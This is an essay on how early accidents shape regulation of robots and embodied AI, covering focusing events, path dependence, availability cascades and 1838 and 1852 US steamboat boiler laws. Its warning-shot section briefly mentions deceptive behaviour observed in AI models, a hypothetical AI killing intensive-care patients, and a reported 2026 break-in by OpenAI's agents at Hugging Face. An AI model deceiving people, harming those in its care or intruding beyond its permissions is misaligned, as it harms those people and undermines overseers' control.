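# How early accidents shape the regulation of robots and embodied AI

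## Early accidents and the three kinds of legal response

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a car, drone, robot arm or humanoid. Like steamboats, airplanes and nuclear reactors, it can kill people by accident. Lawmakers have often written the main rules for such machines soon after an early accident drew public attention, and a good deal of political science suggests that rules are hard to undo once people have organized around them. If so, the first few widely noticed injuries from robots and driverless cars could determine how the law treats these machines for decades. A long historical record bears on whether accidents have that power and whether the rules that follow them make anyone safer.

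Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place the technology where two older ones meet. Most industrial robots have bodies but little autonomy, and most software agents have some autonomy but no body. A system with both can misread a situation and hit someone. Their examples are homely: a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table, or a swarm of robots that gets jammed and runs people over while trying to free itself. (They also concede that the term "embodied AI" is partly marketing, a way to set recent products apart from traditional robotics.)

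The accident that matters for law is the first salient one, meaning the first that the public and lawmakers widely notice. It may come years after a new machine's first accident, which is often obscure. For American nuclear power, the usual candidate is Three Mile Island in 1979, though reactors had failed before.

Governments have responded to such accidents in roughly three ways. The first is a safety regime, a standing system of technical standards, inspection, reporting and investigation that tries to prevent the next accident. The US steamboat law of 1852 is an early example. The second is a protectionist ban, which shields domestic firms or workers from competition, whatever reason its sponsors give. The 2026 US import ban on foreign robots is the obvious recent candidate. The third is a liability structure, the rules on who pays or faces punishment after an injury. Under one such rule,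 a court makes a manufacturer compensate the victim of a defective machine even if nobody proves the manufacturer was careless.

A single statute can combine these three responses, but each acts on something different. A safety regime changes how people build and run the machine, while liability changes what each injury costs the maker. A ban changes who may sell the machine or whether anyone may use it, and may leave the machine itself as dangerous as before.

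### How an accident becomes a lasting rule

The process has three steps, and a different body of research covers each. First, attention rises. Then an existing proposal becomes law while the attention lasts. Finally, some people come to depend on the law.

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. Thomas Birkland, of North Carolina State University, tightened Kingdon's loose definition. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, sets out his version. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals that worse harm is possible. The harm falls on a definable place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. That last condition probably matters more than it seems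 to, because it leaves agencies and companies no time to prepare their own account before the public learns of the event.

Birkland deliberately uses the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which disasters will hold attention, and many don't. DeLeo and colleagues list what helps a disaster hold attention: suddenness, severity, the way people frame the problem, and the institutions already in place. Suddenness can also let officials present an accident as unforeseeable, which shifts the blame from human failure to chance and leaves less for anyone to fix.

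Kingdon distinguished focusing events from indicators, the statistics through which people gradually learn of a problem. If warehouse robots injured one worker a month across a hundred sites, the injuries would eventually appear in the statistics. If a single robot killed a passer-by on camera, the death would be widely known the same day, even if the warehouse robots did more harm over the year.

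Attention alone does not produce a statute. Kingdon describes three streams that run more or less independently: a problem stream of troubles competing for notice, a policy stream of solutions that specialists have already worked out, and a politics stream made up of the national mood, interest groups and the party in power. When advocates join all three, a "policy window" opens, a short period in which a proposal that would have failed before can pass. The proposal has to exist already, because a workable boiler code or a certification scheme for humanoids takes longer to draft than the few weeks that newspapers cover an accident.

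*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) argues that publicity about Love Canal, a contaminated neighborhood in New York State, was crucial to the passage of the 1980 US law on abandoned chemical dumps. But the Environmental Protection Agency had been drafting an ambitious law on the subject before the news coverage began in 1978.

There are two reasons to be cautious about assuming that one disaster opens one policy window. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that single events tend not to open windows. Instead, experience accumulates over several events, sometimes including those in neighboring jurisdictions, until a window opens. And on bitterly contested issues, attention can block policy change. School shootings in the United States regularly capture the agenda but seldom change policy, because each side floods the debate with its own account of the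 problem to crowd out the other's.

The third step explains why the rule stays. The standard treatment of path dependence is *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), by the Harvard political scientist Paul Pierson. In the narrow sense he prefers, path dependence is a process in which each move in one direction makes further moves in that direction more likely, because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder. The process ends in lock-in, when an early rule has become hard to change because firms, agencies, courts and insurers have based their own practices on it.

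Pierson's illustration comes from the economist Brian Arthur. An urn starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same color, and repeats. If the urn holds *r* red balls out of *n*, the chance of drawing red is *r/n*, and drawing red raises the red share from *r/n* to (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1). The first draw moves the share from a half to either two thirds or one third. By the time the urn holds a thousand balls, no single draw can shift the share by even a tenth of a percentage point. The mixture always settles, but a hundred runs would probably give a hundred different mixtures, because the result depends mostly on luck in the early draws, which in this analogy would be the early accidents.

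The urn leaves out why a rule should reinforce itself. Arthur named four causes for technologies, and the economic historian Douglass North extended them to institutions. They carry over to machine safety without much strain:

- Set-up costs: once a government has paid for inspectors and test facilities, using them again is cheap and replacing them is expensive.
- Learning: engineers and regulators get good at the system they have.
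- Coordination: a rule becomes more useful to each party as insurers, suppliers and courts adopt it too.
- Expectations: firms design for the rule they think will survive, and by doing so help it survive.

Pierson thinks that these effects are stronger in politics than in markets. People can't switch to a competing set of laws the way a customer can leave a bad supplier. Politicians have short time horizons, and most legislatures make it easier to block a change than to pass one. It is also hard to tell whether a policy is failing, because politics has nothing like a price. Whoever gains authority under a rule can also use that authority to protect it. As an example of how people adapt to institutions, North says that people will invest in becoming good pirates where institutions reward piracy.

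Two economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, doubt that lock-in does much damage. They argue that if another option is better in the long run, somebody can profit by backing it, so markets will mostly adopt it. If nobody could have known at the time that it was better, they say, calling the outcome a mistake is hindsight. Pierson grants that this has considerable merit for private investment decisions, but replies that nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for it. That seems right for safety rules, except that a firm that would gain from a new rule can lobby for it, and large firms do. So lock-in should be strongest where the people who would gain from a change are scattered, as future passengers are, and the people who would lose are few and know who they are.

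By that reasoning, each kind of response creates its own defenders. A safety regime creates inspectors and certified engineers, and a liability system creates insurers, specialist lawyers and a body of precedent. A ban's defenders are the firms or workers it protects, who may have more money at stake than either of the other groups.

The sociologist James Mahoney set a stricter test for path dependence. In *Path dependence in historical sociology* (2000), in a passage quoted in *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), he required the starting event to be contingent, meaning that prior conditions cannot explain it. He also distinguished self-reinforcing sequences, in which a pattern forms and reproduces itself, from reactive sequences, in which one event provokes the next and the outcome may be quite different from the starting point. Many accounts of accidents that shaped the law have trouble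 meeting the contingency requirement. In the case of Love Canal, a chemical dump was going to leak somewhere and the dump law was already in draft; on that evidence, the accident influenced the date of the law more than its text. Where a proposal already existed, the people who wrote it may deserve more of a historian's attention than the accident.

### How coverage inflates a risk

Public attention to a risk can also reinforce itself. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, a mental shortcut called the availability heuristic. Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a law professor, combined this idea with two kinds of social influence. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk adopt what others seem to believe, and their apparent agreement becomes evidence for the next person. In a reputational cascade, people go along to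 avoid disapproval, whatever they privately think. An "availability cascade" combines the two, usually after a salient event. Each repetition makes the danger easier to recall, which makes it seem likelier and leads to more repetition. Kuran and Sunstein called those who set out to start such a cascade "availability entrepreneurs", a term they applied to companies as well as activists.

Love Canal is the main case. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into an abandoned waterway, covered it with dirt and sold it to the local school board for one dollar. More than 200 houses and a school were built there. The canal overflowed in 1976 after unusually heavy precipitation. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, which the Environmental Protection Agency judged not threatening. But frightening tales of burned children and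 black sludge had already spread, and lawsuits kept the complaints in the news. In June 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, noticed the local coverage and then began organizing her neighbors.

In August 1978 New York's health commissioner declared an emergency at Love Canal, and the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families. In early 1980 a study found chromosomal abnormalities in eleven of thirty-six residents. The press reported it before peer review, and scientists later discredited it. A panel that the governor had appointed endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but this had no visible effect. That May residents held two federal officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Congress passed the dump law, known as Superfund, the same year, with $1.6 billion for five years. In 1982 an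 Environmental Protection Agency study, based on 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater, found no evidence of environmental contamination at Love Canal. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to Superfund.

Kuran and Sunstein tell that story to support a thesis, and they admit in a footnote that a vivid example works on readers through the same heuristic they are describing. Their verdict on the health evidence dates from 1999. Gibbs drew the opposite lesson from the same events, that government protects people from poisoning only when they force it to. Even if Kuran and Sunstein are right about Love Canal, a law written for every abandoned dump in the country could still have been worth having because of the other dumps. They also say that cascades often do good by getting people to face long-neglected problems. Their argument that public alarm persists holds up better. The alarm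 formed between 1978 and 1980, and in 1987 Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems.

*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011), by Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, reports two laboratory experiments that support the same conclusion. In one, participants said how much they would pay to remove a vividly described cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, and the amount did not change when the risk varied tenfold. In the other, participants said how much they would want to be paid to accept a painful but harmless electric shock, and the amount was no different for a 1 percent chance of the shock than for a certainty. If people treat a frightening machine the same way, evidence that it injures someone once in ten million hours rather than once in one million may hardly change their reaction. Hardly anybody has enough ordinary experience of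 a new machine, either, to weigh against a news story about an accident.

### Which disasters changed the law

Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, applied the theory to American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concluded that different kinds of disaster produce different politics. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill did visible, easily photographed damage. It ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had invisible effects, and opinion on nuclear power was already polarized. Its results were less concrete.

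In lecture slides hosted by MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland models attention to a disaster as depending on media coverage, damage and deaths, the scope of the event, how many voices join the discussion, and their attitude to existing policy. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes, which Birkland attributes to earthquakes involving more politics. He also looked at what witnesses told Congress. When a hearing concerned a specific earthquake, they talked mainly about disaster relief; when it did not, they talked about the federal earthquake program, which aims to reduce the hazard. At hurricane hearings, they talked about relief in both cases. So earthquakes had a community of specialists with a preventive program to discuss between disasters, which hurricanes apparently lacked.

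For robots, this suggests looking at who would testify at a hearing about an accident. If the only organized groups are manufacturers and the workers robots might displace, the hearing could easily turn into a debate about trade and jobs.

Passing a law is in any case weak evidence that anyone learned something. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many post-disaster laws simply send more money to existing programs without asking whether the programs work. Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, sorted official responses into five patterns:

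| What happened after the disaster | Birkland's example |
|---|---|
| Abrupt change of policy, little or no attempt to learn | The USA Patriot Act after September 11, 2001 |
| An obviously incomplete investigation that states the obvious or covers official tracks | The White House report on Hurricane Katrina |
| An investigation, and policy changes with little or no relation to it | The Department of Homeland Security, launched two days before the September 11 commission |
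| A careful investigation, no change | Some aviation safety inquiries |
| A careful investigation, then changes based on it | The inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 |

Only the Columbia pattern meets his standard for learning. He calls the reports that come out of the first three "fantasy learning documents" and considers them quite common. Their purpose is to show that somebody is doing something. Engineers who investigate a disaster tend to recommend more spending on infrastructure, and people who already had a cause tend to see the disaster as confirming it.

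At Duke University, the historian Edward Balleisen and his colleagues Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener ran a larger comparison of how governments in industrialized democracies respond to crises. Their book, *Policy Shock* (2017), has ten case studies on offshore oil, nuclear power and finance. The responses range from cosmetic measures that mask inaction, through transparency rules and stronger incentives, to reorganized agencies and tighter standards.

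Balleisen's *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014), a set of conference slides from when the book was in preparation, suggests what makes legal change more likely to be substantive rather than symbolic. Significant change is more likely when the government had already invested in a reform that opponents had blocked, when the harm is severe and has recognizable victims and villains, and when people feel that the same thing could happen to them. An effective story about the crisis also helps, as does a series of crises, which adds political pressure and gives specialists time to refine their ideas. Balleisen put the usual duration at a decade or more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a brief window. Perhaps the window determines whether a reform starts, while its final form depends on the slow work of assessing causes and writing detailed rules. If so, a year or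 two after a robot accident is too early to judge the legal response.

Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, warned that a history assembled from famous accidents and the laws that followed will overstate the link between them, because some crises change little and some regulation arrives without any crisis. He also noted that as a society gets safer, each remaining disaster may look more scandalous, in which case less serious accidents become salient over time.

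The project's main recommendation was that governments keep a standing expert body to find the causes of a crisis and propose changes, instead of improvising a commission each time. Balleisen's models for this body were the US National Transportation Safety Board and the Dutch Safety Board. The recommendation is directly relevant to Birkland's complaint, since a permanent investigator has less need to produce a report that looks like action.

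### The dispute over "warning shots"

People who worry about advanced AI use the term "warning shot" for an accident serious enough to reveal a larger danger and small enough to recover from. Some expect, and a few openly hope, that such an accident will lead to good rules where arguments have not. Others think people learn nothing from an accident if they have no explanation or remedy ready.

A good deal of history supports the hopeful side. In *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, Lupo (2023) describes incidents as recurring throughout the regulation of advanced technology, because complex machines have weak points that nobody finds in advance and trade secrecy hides some others until an investigation. Aviation is his best example. Analysis of air accidents helped produce the "Swiss cheese" model, in which a disaster happens when gaps in several layers of defense line up. It also contributed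 to specific rules, such as the English tests for pilots and air traffic controllers that the International Civil Aviation Organization introduced in 2008. Lupo's other main example is the car. In the 1960s, American policy moved from trying to prevent every collision to requiring cars that protect people when they crash, and part of the responsibility shifted from drivers to manufacturers.

The car case doesn't quite support the hopeful view. Lupo cites a toll of some 50,000 American deaths a year by 1966, which in Kingdon's terms is an indicator. The deaths had been accumulating for decades, and a rule that arrives after so many is weak evidence of learning from accidents. Aviation is stronger evidence, but there the learning came from the routine investigation of many crashes.

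In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025), Holly Elmore, the founder of the advocacy group PauseAI US, argues against relying on AI "warning shots". She argues that an event works as a warning only if it confirms something people already know would be alarming, is recognizable at once, and points to a next step. In her hypothetical example, an AI that controls equipment in intensive care units decides that its patients would be better off dead, and several thousand die. One hospital reports a power outage, another reports a bad firmware update, and lawyers offer explanations that suit their clients. By the time investigators establish the cause, much of the public has moved on, and the next such event is less shocking.

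Her example from AI itself is deceptive behavior in models. Observers had long said it would be a moment to stop, but when researchers observed something like it, the experts argued over whether it counted. In the comments below her essay, a reader quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who makes the stronger claim that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation." Because nothing terrible happened, anyone who wants to can dismiss the event as a minor bug. Gwern cites the Cold War, when nuclear near misses persuaded some people that the danger was extreme and others that the system worked.

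Both sides can cite Chernobyl as evidence. Within five months of the 1986 explosion, governments adopted two treaties, on notification and on assistance, which was unusually fast for international law. They worked through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957, had expert staff and included the Soviet Union as a member.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI itself called the incident a warning shot. California sued the company that November, alleging inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The lawsuit is a liability response and didn't require a new statute.

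The skeptics have the stronger case on the mechanism, since nearly everything in Kingdon, Birkland and Balleisen supports the view that prior preparation determines what an accident produces. But Elmore's remedy, teaching the public a worldview in advance, differs somewhat from the preparation in the historical cases. Before Love Canal, an agency already had a draft, and before the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress had been stuck on a bill for fourteen years. Public outrage created the pressure to act, and it does not seem to have depended on the public learning a worldview first.

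Robots may also be more likely than chatbots to produce a clear warning. When a delivery robot crushes a child's foot, there is a known location, victim and manufacturer, and probably a video, so the accident meets almost every part of Birkland's definition. Elmore's hospital scenario is less clear because the deaths are spread over many sites and look like ordinary equipment failure. Embodied AI can fail in either way, and the diffuse failures could do more harm while drawing less notice.

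All of this favors whichever proposal is ready, whether or not it is the safest, and a tariff or a ban can be ready sooner than a technical standard. Perlo and colleagues expect that headline-grabbing breakthroughs or threats could quickly push embodied AI up the policy agenda, and they want mandatory testing and certification and clearer liability rules worked out before then. They also worry about haste, because the European Union's AI Act and machinery rules already overlap in confusing ways for robots, and another law written without regard to either could make safety worse.

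### How to tell whether a rule made people safer

Supporters of a rule usually cite the number of deaths before and after it. That comparison is misleading in several ways, but correcting it takes only arithmetic. The figures below are invented.

Exposure is the amount of use over which accidents occur, measured in units such as passenger-miles or robot-hours. Suppose ten people died over ten million robot-hours before a rule, and eight died over four million hours after it. Deaths fell by a fifth, but deaths per million hours doubled, from one to two. The rule, or something else, reduced use of the robots, and the people who kept using them were in more danger than before.

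The next comparison is with the existing trend. Most machines get safer as engineers and users gain experience, with or without a new law. If the death rate was already falling by 5 percent a year, five more years at that pace would cut it by about 23 percent (0.95 to the fifth power is 0.77). Only a fall beyond that can be credited to the rule. Legislators also tend to act after an unusually bad year, which tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, so a rule passed at the peak will look successful even if it had no effect.

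Small numbers make this worse. If a risk causes two deaths a year on average, and the deaths are independent, about one year in seven will have none by chance alone. A good reporting system can also raise the number of recorded injuries because people have started to record them, so a safety regime may look harmful in its first years.

Finally, restricting a technology can cause harm through whatever people use instead. Balleisen's slides list such "risk-risk trade-offs" among the things policymakers should weigh after a crisis, and Wiener's slides count "ancillary impacts" alongside risk reduction and cost. Suppose a ban stops driverless cars from covering *E* miles at a death rate of *r* per mile. If people still make a share *s* of those journeys in human-driven cars with a death rate of *a*, the ban changes total deaths by *E*(*sa* − *r*). If *E* is a billion miles, *r* is 0.6 deaths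 per hundred million miles, *a* is 1.2 and *s* is four fifths, the ban prevents 6 deaths and causes 9.6. The official count of driverless-car deaths would still be zero, because it leaves out deaths in human-driven cars. At these death rates, total deaths stay the same only if people stop making half the journeys.

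## Steamboat explosions and the American laws of 1838 and 1852

The steamboat was the first machine to get a federal safety law in the United States. Commercial service began on the Hudson River in 1807, and a boiler explosion first killed people in 1816. Congress passed the first such law in 1838 but did not pass one with a clear effect on explosions until 1852.

### Why boilers burst

A typical boiler on a western steamboat was an iron cylinder 32 feet long and 42 inches across, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. Two flues, or wide tubes, carried hot gas from the furnace through the water inside. A boat might have seven such boilers side by side, often directly below the passengers.

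Eastern boats on calm rivers ran at 4 to 8 pounds of steam pressure per square inch. On the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries, captains had to fight swift currents in shallow water, so they wanted light, cheap and powerful engines. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) puts the pressure in those engines at 50 to 125 pounds in the early years and more than 200 by the mid-1850s. A boiler at 200 pounds per square inch could explode with the energy of about 300 pounds of dynamite.

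Most observers blamed explosions on low water, though bad iron or a cracked rivet hole could also start one. On a steamboat, only about an inch of water covered the flues and kept the metal from overheating. If the level dropped below the flues, the bare iron softened and could give way. The main engine drove the pumps that refilled the boiler, so they stopped whenever the boat stopped, while the crew kept the fires going to save time. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) point out in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that this is why boats overwhelmingly blew up at or near docks. A separately powered pump, nicknamed the "doctor", fixed the problem, but it came into widespread use only in the years just before 1852.

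### From the first explosion to the first law

Congress could have acted earlier. In 1824 the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbor and killed 13 people. A House committee reported a bill in response, but Congress was occupied with other business and didn't pass it. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed about 60. Two years later a House committee drafted a bill that would have tested boilers every three months at three times their permitted pressure, but did nothing to promote it. Several states passed their own laws, beginning with Alabama in 1826. These were nearly useless, because a boat going from New Orleans to Pittsburgh passed through the waters of ten states, and a federal court refused to apply Louisiana's rules to such a boat.

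On April 25, 1838, the *Moselle* took on a group of immigrants from a raft just above Cincinnati. Her boilers exploded as she pulled away, and wreckage and pieces of bodies landed as far as the Kentucky shore, a quarter mile away. Langlois and colleagues give the death toll as 151. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports more than 300 people aboard and 117 survivors, which would mean over 180 dead.

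The Senate had already passed a steamboat bill that winter, at President Van Buren's urging, but the House had refused to take it up. After the *Moselle* explosion, the House passed the bill, which became law on July 7. As at Love Canal, the accident probably affected the date of the law more than its content. Other steamboats were lost around the same time. Brockmann, a historian of the steamboat debates, quotes a contemporary who had just heard of the loss of the *Pulaski* that summer and wrote that the "Nation must shake off its apathy about steam navigation." The same writer listed the *Pulaski* with the *Moselle* and the *Home*, lost the previous October.

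Congress also had good technical advice by then. After the Memphis explosion, the House had asked Samuel Ingham, the Secretary of the Treasury, to look into boilers. Ingham read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, was planning its own inquiry, and offered it money. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, sent him a list of experiments and a budget of $1,500. Historians generally count the funding as the first federal grant for scientific research.

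Bache's group built a small glass boiler with brass ends, so that they could watch the water, and a larger iron one. They also blew up boilers in a quarry. Their results disposed of several popular theories:

- Many engineers believed that water thrown onto red-hot iron flashed into steam and burst the boiler. The group found that adding water lowered the pressure, and that more water lowered it further.
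- Others thought that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. It did not.
- Western steamboat men held that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. The group raised the pressure gradually and got an equally violent one.

A second team, under the chemist Walter Johnson, measured how heat weakened iron and copper. The Institute sent its findings to Congress in 1836 and 1837 with a twenty-section draft bill that specified metals, minimum plate thickness and a pressure test. Congress left nearly all of this out of the 1838 law.

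### The two laws compared

What Congress passed in 1838 was an *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, thirteen sections long. In August 1852, the U.S. Congress amended it with a law of forty-four sections. For passenger boats the main differences were these:

| | 1838 | 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of inspector | A federal judge appoints someone "skilled and competent" when an owner applies (s. 3) | Officials name two inspectors in each major port, one for hulls and one for boilers; the President appoints nine supervisors (ss. 9, 18) |
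| Pay | The owner pays the inspector $5 for the hull and $5 for the boilers (ss. 4, 5) | The government pays a salary; the owner pays $20 to $35 a year to the customs collector (ss. 31, 33) |
| Boiler standard | "Sound and fit for use", in the inspector's opinion (s. 5) | Stamped wrought-iron plate of set thickness; a yearly water-pressure test; at most 110 pounds of working pressure for a standard new high-pressure boiler, tested at 165 (ss. 9, 13–16) |
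| Water supply | No requirement; crews must open the safety valve at stops (s. 7) | Pumps must keep water four inches above the flues in high-pressure boilers, moving or not (s. 9) |
| Engineers | Owners must hire "experienced and skilful" ones (s. 6) | Inspectors examine and license them yearly, and can revoke the license (s. 9) |
| Crime | Manslaughter for a death through negligence, up to ten years' hard labor (s. 12) | Fines and up to 18 months' prison for tampering with valves, or for an explosion after letting the water run low (ss. 11, 12) |
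| Civil liability | An explosion counts as evidence of negligence until the owner disproves it (s. 13) | Owners pay in full for harm from breaking these rules or from known defects (s. 30) |

The 1838 law relied mostly on holding people responsible after an accident. Its inspections were weak because inspectors competed for five-dollar fees, and a boat that traveled any distance could choose among them. Even without that competition, a visual check with no pressure test would have been nearly worthless.

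Few people were punished, either. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008), a history of American administrative law, reports only eighteen federal prosecutions in the first ten years. Nine led to convictions, and officials remitted some or all of the penalty in six of those. Juries were unwilling to treat an engineer's ordinary carelessness as manslaughter.

Section 13, the rule on evidence, put the burden of proof on the owner, which brought the law closer to the strict liability of modern product law. In 1848 the Commissioner of Patents told the Senate that, by several accounts, the rule had driven responsible owners out of the business. Those accounts are hard to reconcile with the small number of lawsuits. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay a judgment.

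Two of the law's technical requirements were mistakes. One made owners replace rope steering lines with iron rods or chains, which made boats so hard to handle that Congress dropped the rule in 1843. The other required opening the safety valve at every stop, which the Commissioner reported could set off an explosion under some conditions.

The Commissioner wanted licensed engineers and heavier civil liability. Congress took the licensing and created a permanent inspection agency instead of heavier liability. (Langlois and colleagues write that the 1852 law removed the presumption of negligence at the owners' request. No clause does so expressly. Section 44 repeals only whatever was inconsistent with the new law.)

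The supervising inspectors first met in October 1852 and had a working set of regulations by January, when the law began to take effect on the western rivers. In March 1853 the Cincinnati inspectors suspended several pilots after a collision in fog because they had not sounded bells and whistles at least every two minutes. Mashaw thinks that staff and powers of this kind account for the improvement that followed. There is a decent argument for this, because the engineering requirements in the 1852 law were still cruder than those France had imposed since 1823, and Congress had set the test pressure at one and a half times the working pressure, half the three times that the Franklin Institute had recommended.

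### What happened to explosions

Officials soon declared the law a success, citing 1,571 deaths on western rivers in the five years before it and 315 in the five years after. But the earlier figure came from newspapers, which probably exaggerated, and neither figure was adjusted for the growth in traffic.

Langlois and colleagues used better data. One of them, David Denault, had corrected the newspaper counts of explosions against two steamboat directories and updated earlier estimates of the miles traveled by passengers and crew on the western rivers. Their published rates are per person-mile, with crew included, but can be converted to passenger-miles. In 1852 there were 0.117 deaths per million person-miles over 2,035.5 million person-miles, or 238 deaths. Passengers traveled 1,420 million of those miles, so the rate was 168 deaths per billion passenger-miles. In 1853 it was 6. The table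 groups years because the rate varies widely from year to year. The converted rates still include crew deaths.

| Years | Explosions per billion passenger-miles | Deaths per billion passenger-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 62 | 320 |
| 1833–37 | 36 | 348 |
| 1838 | 36 | 732 |
| 1839–42 | 15 | 129 |
| 1843–47 | 14 | 112 |
| 1848–52 | 12 | 154 |
| 1853–57 | 3.3 | 26 |
| 1858–60 | 3.1 | 60 |

(The years 1830 to 1832 are missing because the printed mileage for 1830 repeats that of 1828.)

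The explosion rate was falling long before 1852. To separate the law from that trend, Langlois and colleagues fitted this equation to the 36 years from 1825 to 1860:

ln(explosions per million person-miles) = −18.9 − 0.176 × time + 1.75 × ln(fleet age) + 4.13 × ln(people per boat) − 1.05 × law

The variable "law" is 0 through 1852 and 1 afterward. Its coefficient means that, with the other factors held constant, the explosion rate after the law was e^(−1.05), or 35 percent, of what it would otherwise have been. For deaths, the coefficient is −1.755, which means the rate was 17 percent of what it would otherwise have been. Both results are statistically significant at the 1 percent level. The time coefficient implies that explosions were also falling by about 16 percent a year for other reasons. A similar variable for the 1838 law was never significant.

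The paper also repeats the analysis with false dates for the 1852 law, to check whether any year would give the same result. The false dates of 1848 and 1850 showed no significant effect, while 1854 and 1856 showed a weaker effect than the real date. For a further test of whether the whole relationship changed after the law, the paper reports a statistic of 5.3 against a threshold of 2.7. The printed inputs give about 3.9, which is still above the threshold.

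Finally, they projected the pre-law trend forward. In 1853 the actual explosion rate was 77 percent below the projection, but by 1860 it was only 42 percent below, because the projection kept falling. Multiplying their projected rates by the miles traveled gives about 131 explosions over the eight years, compared with the 47 that happened. At the 1848–52 rate of 13 deaths per explosion, the difference comes to roughly 1,100 lives.

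The conclusion about 1838 is less certain than the one about 1852. The explosion rate fell by more than half right after the 1838 law and stayed down, which suggests the law had an effect. But 1831 and 1832 had only two explosions each, without any federal law, so the high rate of the mid-1830s may have been partly bad luck. The paper doesn't give the 1838 estimate or its margin of error. It seems fair to say that the law had no demonstrable effect, but saying it had no effect goes too far.

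The figure of 16 percent a year holds crowding constant, but boats were getting more crowded, so passengers did not see safety improve that much. Between 1839–42 and 1848–52 the explosion rate fell by only about a fifth, and the death rate rose. In the last row of the table, explosions stayed rare but each one killed about 19 people, up from 8 in the preceding five years. Crowding may also explain that increase.

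Boatbuilders were also adopting doctor pumps, glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler heads around 1852, and a variable that switches on in 1853 can't separate the effects of this equipment from those of the law. But the two overlap, because a rule that the boiler must have water even when the boat is standing still more or less requires a doctor pump. Congress was therefore making the better owners' practice compulsory for everyone who carried passengers. Denault himself had been more skeptical. According to Bernhardt, he could not show in his 1993 dissertation that the inspection service had reduced deaths and injuries, and he gave more credit to federal research on the strength of boiler iron.

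### What is left of Burke's account

For a long time the standard history was a 1966 article by John G. Burke, a historian of technology. He argued that an unregulated industry was failing to protect its passengers, that scientists and an alarmed public pressed for action, and that Americans reluctantly gave up the belief that government should leave private business alone.

Langlois and colleagues wrote their paper mainly to dispute that there was a failure. They point out that, measured by explosion deaths per mile, steamboats were about as dangerous as cars were for most of the twentieth century, though this comparison leaves out fires and snags and counts car deaths per vehicle-mile. They are right that explosions per mile had fallen a long way since the 1820s. But the death rate was higher in the five years before the 1852 law than in the previous five, so people had reason to think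 the problem was getting worse.

Mashaw disputes the ideological part of Burke's argument. Members of Congress raised almost no constitutional objections to either law, and their doubts in 1832 were mostly about whether they knew enough to write one. He accepts Burke's claim that the 1852 law created the first federal agency to supervise a private industry in detail. Burke's belief that regulation saved lives is also still supported, at least for the 1852 law, though safety was already improving before it passed. The scientists had less influence than Burke suggested, since Congress ignored most of the Franklin Institute's recommendations for sixteen years.

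### The safety guard

One piece of the Institute's work did get into the 1852 law, with poor results. Section 9 required high-pressure boilers to carry a metal alloy that would melt if the boiler got too hot and let steam escape. The Institute had found that steam pressure squeezed some of the ingredients out of the alloy in such devices, which changed its melting point. Bache addressed this by enclosing the alloy in a tube.

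Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh inventor, sold a similar device, the Evans Patent Safety Guard, which used the melting alloy to warn the engineer of danger. It had some passionate supporters. After the steamboat captain Thomas Haldeman saw the *Knoxville* blow up at the next wharf in New Orleans in December 1850, he called for a federal law requiring Evans's guard on every boat. Congress never named the guard in the statute, but the Treasury Department promoted it, and by 1855 it was on hundreds of steamboats.

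The engineers hated the guards, calling them "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances". Their resistance was partly professional pride, and they had long been in the habit of disabling safety valves too, but they also had a serious safety argument. A pilot caught in a strong current sometimes needed a burst of extra power to avoid hitting the bank or another boat, and collisions and sinkings drowned many passengers. A guard that released steam at the wrong moment could cause a collision while preventing an explosion. The guards apparently didn't work well, either. In 1854 the chemist James Booth began trying to produce an alloy that melted at a reliable temperature, and the work went on for years. The engineers began to resist openly in 1859, and in the early 1860s the inspectors, many of them former steamboat men, quietly gave up on the guards.

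Congress also prescribed the type and thickness of iron for boilers, but quarter-inch wrought iron was already the usual material on western boats. By contrast, Congress required the alloy mechanism before anyone could make it work reliably. The pressure test in the same section avoided that problem because it measured a result, whether a finished boiler could hold the required pressure (165 pounds for a standard boiler). The supervising inspectors seem to have preferred rules based on results. When they approved a safety device, they made clear that others that worked as well were still acceptable.

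### What lasted

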